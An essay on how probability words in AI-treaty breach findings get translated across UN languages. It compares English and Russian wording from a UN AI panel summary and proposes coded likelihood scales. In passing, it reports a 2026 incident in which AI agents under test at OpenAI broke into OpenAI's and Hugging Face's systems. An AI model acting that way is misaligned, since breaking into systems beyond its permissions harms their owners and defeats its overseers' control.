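Governments have already negotiated one AI treaty, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI, human rights and democracy. It does not ban the training of any type of system, and it leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means. Its English and French texts are equally authentic. A red-lines agreement open to every state would more naturally follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose texts in all six UN languages are equally authentic.

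Scientists have drafted their own red lines at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between mainly Western and Chinese researchers, who publish their statements in English and Chinese. In their 2024 statement from Beijing, the participants proposed, among other limits, that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A rule like this needs no probability word, but a finding that somebody broke it usually would, because inspectors seldom have complete evidence.

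### How two scientific assessments use "likely"

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. In its summary, they write that AI "will likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks and that risk management "will likely" fail to prevent some incidents, but they give no percentages for "likely". They also call it "plausible" that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. These outcomes are mutually exclusive, so "plausible" cannot mean "more likely than not" for all three.

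Governments started the Safety Report so that institutions could act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of each risk. That is hard for readers who cannot tell whether "likely" means 55% or 95%. Bengio and colleagues partly make up for this by including forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the OECD. The UK government's page for the 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), offered translated summaries, including one in Arabic, and the government also published one in Chinese.

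The second assessment comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or AI Panel, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025 with 40 members from all regions. The panel's task is to inform policy without prescribing it, so it could not rule on a breach. It released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its next annual report will inform a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027.

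The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had translations ready far sooner than the IPCC did in 2021. At the release, the web page for its *Preliminary Report* offered the summary in all six official UN languages and the full report in English and French. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that the full report was also available in six languages. A full Spanish version existed that month, so the UN may have added the remaining translations after the launch.

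The English summary uses "likely" and "may" without a likelihood scale. The table compares four of its phrases with the official Russian summary.

| English | Russian | Literal meaning of the Russian |
|---|---|---|
| "will likely be shaped by" | по-видимому, будут зависеть от | "apparently, will depend on" |
| "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60%" | по некоторым оценкам, позволил сократить рабочую нагрузку приблизительно на 60 процентов | "by some estimates, made it possible to reduce the workload by approximately 60 per cent" |
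| "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | может привести к катастрофическим результатам | "may lead to catastrophic results" |
| "independent capability and risk assessments" | предоставления независимого потенциала и проведения оценки рисков | "providing independent capacity and carrying out risk assessment" |

The third phrase is a close match, as are most of the translations of "may" elsewhere in the summary. In the first, "likely" becomes *po-vidimomu* ("apparently"), which marks the claim as an inference but hardly suggests a probability. This is also a third Russian translation of "likely" in UN documents, after the IPCC's *veroyatno* and the stronger phrase in the letter on Saraqib. A Russian official who read all three would have no reason to think that the English word was the same each time.

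The Russian clearly mistranslates the last phrase. The English refers to institutions that could independently assess the capabilities and risks of AI systems, but the Russian leaves out the assessment of capabilities. The English is compressed, which makes this mistake easy to make. The omission is unfortunate because a body that judged breaches would depend on such assessments.

In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on an incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI had broken into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to its page, the brief doesn't estimate how probable a severe loss of control is. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026), the Panel warned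 that this uncertainty is no evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. When inspectors cannot judge a case, a breach body could follow this example instead of calling a breach "about as likely as not".

### A hypothetical finding on a banned system

In a hypothetical case, an AI agreement bans training systems above a computing limit, and Country A accuses Country B of having trained one. Inspectors visit Country B's data centres and conclude that the probability of a breach is about 25%. Using a scale like the IPCC's, they report that it is "unlikely" that Country B trained a banned system, and give the range (0–33%) only in a footnote. The translator follows the IPCC's Chinese scale and writes 乙国不可能训练过被禁系统. In ordinary Chinese, this means that Country B cannot have trained a banned system.

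The table shows what each government could claim about this finding, and about a finding of "likely" (66–100%) that the translator renders as 可能.

| | "Unlikely" | "Likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, quoting the English | There may be as much as a one-in-three chance of a breach, so inspections must continue. | A breach is about twice as probable as no breach, or more, so the agreed consequences must follow. |
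| Country B, quoting the Chinese | The body has ruled out a breach, so Country A must withdraw the accusation. | The body found only that a breach may have happened, so Country B deserves the benefit of the doubt. |

Both governments could argue their case without misquoting the text. Country A could point to the footnote, but Country B could answer that the finding itself, in an official language, uses a word every Chinese speaker understands.

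Both translations weaken the accusation, which does not always help a government that works in Chinese. If China accused another country of a breach and the inspectors found the breach "likely", many Chinese officials would take this to mean that the evidence was evenly balanced. They might drop a justified complaint, or conclude that the inspectors were protecting the other country.

The Chinese version of "unlikely" also puts the body's reputation at risk. Suppose a defector later proves that Country B did train the system. If the inspectors' estimates are sound, about one in four cases that they put at 25% will turn out to be breaches, so the English finding was not necessarily a mistake. But the Chinese version would be wrong, because in it the inspectors declared the training impossible.

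### A procedure in seven steps

A new body could adopt the seven remedies examined so far in sequence, though nobody has tried them all together. Some are based on experiments, others on the practice of existing organisations, and a few are only proposals.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Agree on the scale in all official languages, as an annex, before any case arises | Borrowed from treaties and chemical labels |
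| 2. Test the words on delegates and officials | Tested on the public, accountants and intelligence analysts; merely proposed for delegates |
| 3. Print the range in every finding | Tested |
| 4. Fix one translation per term | Borrowed from accounting standards and chemical labels |
| 5. Have speakers of each language compare all versions before release | Merely proposed |
| 6. State which version or number prevails | Prevailing text borrowed from treaties; number over word merely proposed |
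| 7. Provide for correction | Borrowed from UN practice and treaty law |

Work on keeping the terms consistent should start during the treaty negotiations, when no government knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused. A likelihood scale could go in an annex that is an integral part of the treaty, as the annexes to the Chemical Weapons Convention are. The European Union's 2008 regulation on chemical labels is a closer model for the scale itself. One of its annexes gives each warning a code and a fixed text in every official EU language. Code H351 stands for "Suspected of causing cancer" in English and *Susceptible de provoquer le cancer* ("capable of causing cancer") in French. The English seems to express doubt about the evidence, while the French seems to describe a property of the substance, but an inspector can tell from the code that both labels express the same classification.

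A likelihood scale could have codes too, such as P1 for the lowest grade. The annex should also contain wording for "the inspectors could not determine this" and a separate set of confidence levels. The words for confidence should not resemble those for likelihood, which they do in the IPCC's Russian version.

The words in this first draft should stay provisional until the second step is complete. Officials from each language group would read sample findings and write down their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each term conveys, first seeing the term alone and then with its range. A randomly chosen half should read a finding against their own country, and the rest a finding against another. If the two groups give different numbers for the same word, the accusation is affecting how officials read the word, which translators cannot correct.

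If 70 out of 100 officials place a word within its range, the true share among all such officials is probably within 9 percentage points of 70%. With 30 officials, the margin grows to about 16 points, which is too wide for choosing between two similar words. A delegation may have only a handful of people, so governments would have to lend staff from their ministries to reach a large enough sample.

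The third step, printing the range, has the best evidence to support it. In the hypothetical case, the inspectors would write "unlikely (0–33%)". The Chinese version could follow the "possibility is low" pattern: 乙国训练过被禁系统的可能性低（0–33%）. Someone who read this sentence in a newspaper, without the annex, would still see that there is some chance of a breach.

The annex should fix a whole sentence pattern in each language, such as "The inspectors find it [term] ([range]) that [statement]". If it fixes only a single word for each term, as in the fourth step, grammar can force a translator to change that word, as may have happened in the Russian letter on Saraqib. With a fixed pattern, a simple computer search could confirm that every version contains the exact wording. The same search would have found the Arabic phrases in the IPCC's 2021 summary that do not appear on its scale.

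The inspectors would still have to decide what the statement claims. The AI Panel discussed the OpenAI incident mainly as a case of AI agents with misaligned goals. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that it was a failure of corporate oversight. On the same evidence, "the agents pursued a goal that nobody gave them" and "the company failed to contain its agents" could have very different probabilities. If a finding combined the two claims, governments reading it in any language would be left arguing about which one the probability term described.

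The fifth step goes beyond the IPCC's planned language sub-committees, which would each compare one translation with the English. Comparing all fifteen pairs of the six versions would be slow for a whole report, but it is a modest job for the graded sentences if they all follow a fixed pattern. Staff who speak the languages could do it, and so could experts like those on the AI Panel, whose members include people from Egypt, China, the United Kingdom, France, Russia and Spain. The reviewers should be able to report a departure from the annex but not to propose a softer or stronger word.

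The body should then release the graded sentences in all official languages at the same time, even if the rest of the report follows weeks later. Otherwise journalists will translate the English themselves, and official translations delayed as long as the OPCW's would come too late for the news coverage.

For the sixth step, the agreement should provide that the number prevails over the word. This rule favours no language, since the range is the same in all of them. A number could still be misprinted, as one was in the Russian version of the IPCC's scale, so the code and the annex should settle any conflict between printed ranges. The rest of the finding, which Article 33 of the Vienna Convention does not cover, needs an ordinary rule, for example that the source version prevails.

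Corrections should state the old and the new wording in every official language. The AI Panel promises to post updated versions of its brief and list the earlier ones with them. Doing the same for findings would let an accused state show what the body originally published. Correcting a word should never change the grade. If the inspectors change their minds about the probability, they should issue a new finding and give their reasons.

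Correcting the annex is different because it is part of a treaty. Article 79 of the Vienna Convention allows states to correct authentic texts that do not agree with one another. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's fast procedure for technical changes to its annexes, a change recommended by the Executive Council takes effect unless a party objects within 90 days. An AI agreement could adopt the same procedure to replace a word that later tests showed to be misleading. The new word should apply only to later findings.

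### One language, only numbers, or no grades

More simply, the parties could agree that one language version prevails if the texts differ. Japan and South Korea did this in their 1965 treaty on basic relations, which made the Japanese, Korean and English texts equally authentic but gave priority to the English if interpretations diverged. English was neutral between those two countries, but it would not be between the United States and China. A third language such as French would leave both dependent on a text that few of their officials could check.

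A controlling language also settles only the legal dispute. Chinese officials would still read the Chinese version first and form their impression from it. Those who read the English might get a weaker impression than native speakers would.

Using numbers without words would keep findings more consistent across languages, because numbers need no translation. But each government would then choose its own word for "0–33%", such as "unlikely" or "not excluded". If the finding includes an official word, the other side can at least quote it in reply.

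The third alternative is to drop grades and limit findings to "breach", "no breach" or "not determined". This suits a court, which has to decide whether a state is responsible. But these findings still depend on a standard of proof, which is usually a phrase with no number attached. In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice held that it had to be "fully convinced" of such grave charges. The OPCW team that attributed the Saraqib attack looked for "reasonable grounds to believe". Translators need equivalents for these phrases too, and readers can disagree about how much certainty each requires.

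A yes-or-no ruling also doesn't show how close the case was. If the standard is 95% and the evidence supports a 90% probability of a breach, the body would have to report that it had not established a breach, and the accused state would announce that it had been cleared. The misunderstanding that 不可能 causes in Chinese would then arise in all six languages.

When a ruling is needed, it would be better for the inspectors to grade the facts and for a court or a council of the parties to compare the grade with a threshold in the agreement. A follow-up inspection might require a probability of at least 33%, and penalties at least 95%. The thresholds should fall on the boundaries between grades. If penalties began at 75%, a finding of "likely" (66–100%) would not show whether a case had met the threshold.

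### Ambiguity and bargaining

Some governments may not want this much clarity, because vague language lets two sides sign a text that they read differently. The communiqué that established diplomatic relations between the United States and China in 1979 is an example. In the English version, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese version uses 承认 (*chéngrèn*), which usually means "recognise" or "admit". Each government has relied on its own text, and a demand for identical wording might have prevented the agreement.

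This is a serious argument for vagueness in a diplomatic statement, but it is weaker for a breach finding, because governments have to act on a finding, often quickly. Wagman argues that restraint is rational only for a side that is sufficiently confident that the other is also constrained. A finding that reassures one government and alarms the other cannot provide that confidence. The differences in the hypothetical case are also accidental rather than negotiated, and the two sides might not notice them until the dispute had begun. States that want room for manoeuvre can leave the consequences flexible, for example by letting a council decide whether to impose a penalty once the threshold has been met.

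Governments may also bargain over the numbers. If penalties began at 66%, the accuser would press for 67% and the accused for 65%, although no inspector can measure a probability that finely. Leaving out the numbers would not prevent bargaining. According to Ben Embarek, the experts behind the WHO–China study bargained over the laboratory pathway without using any percentages.

The body could limit the pressure by having each inspector write down an estimate before any discussion and then taking the median. If five inspectors gave 60, 70, 75, 75 and 80%, the median would be 75%, and a government would have to sway two of them to bring it below 66%. Governments could comment on the evidence but would not see the grade until it was final. Under this proposal, publishing the individual estimates would show that the grade did not depend on one person, but including names would let governments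 know whom to pressure next time.
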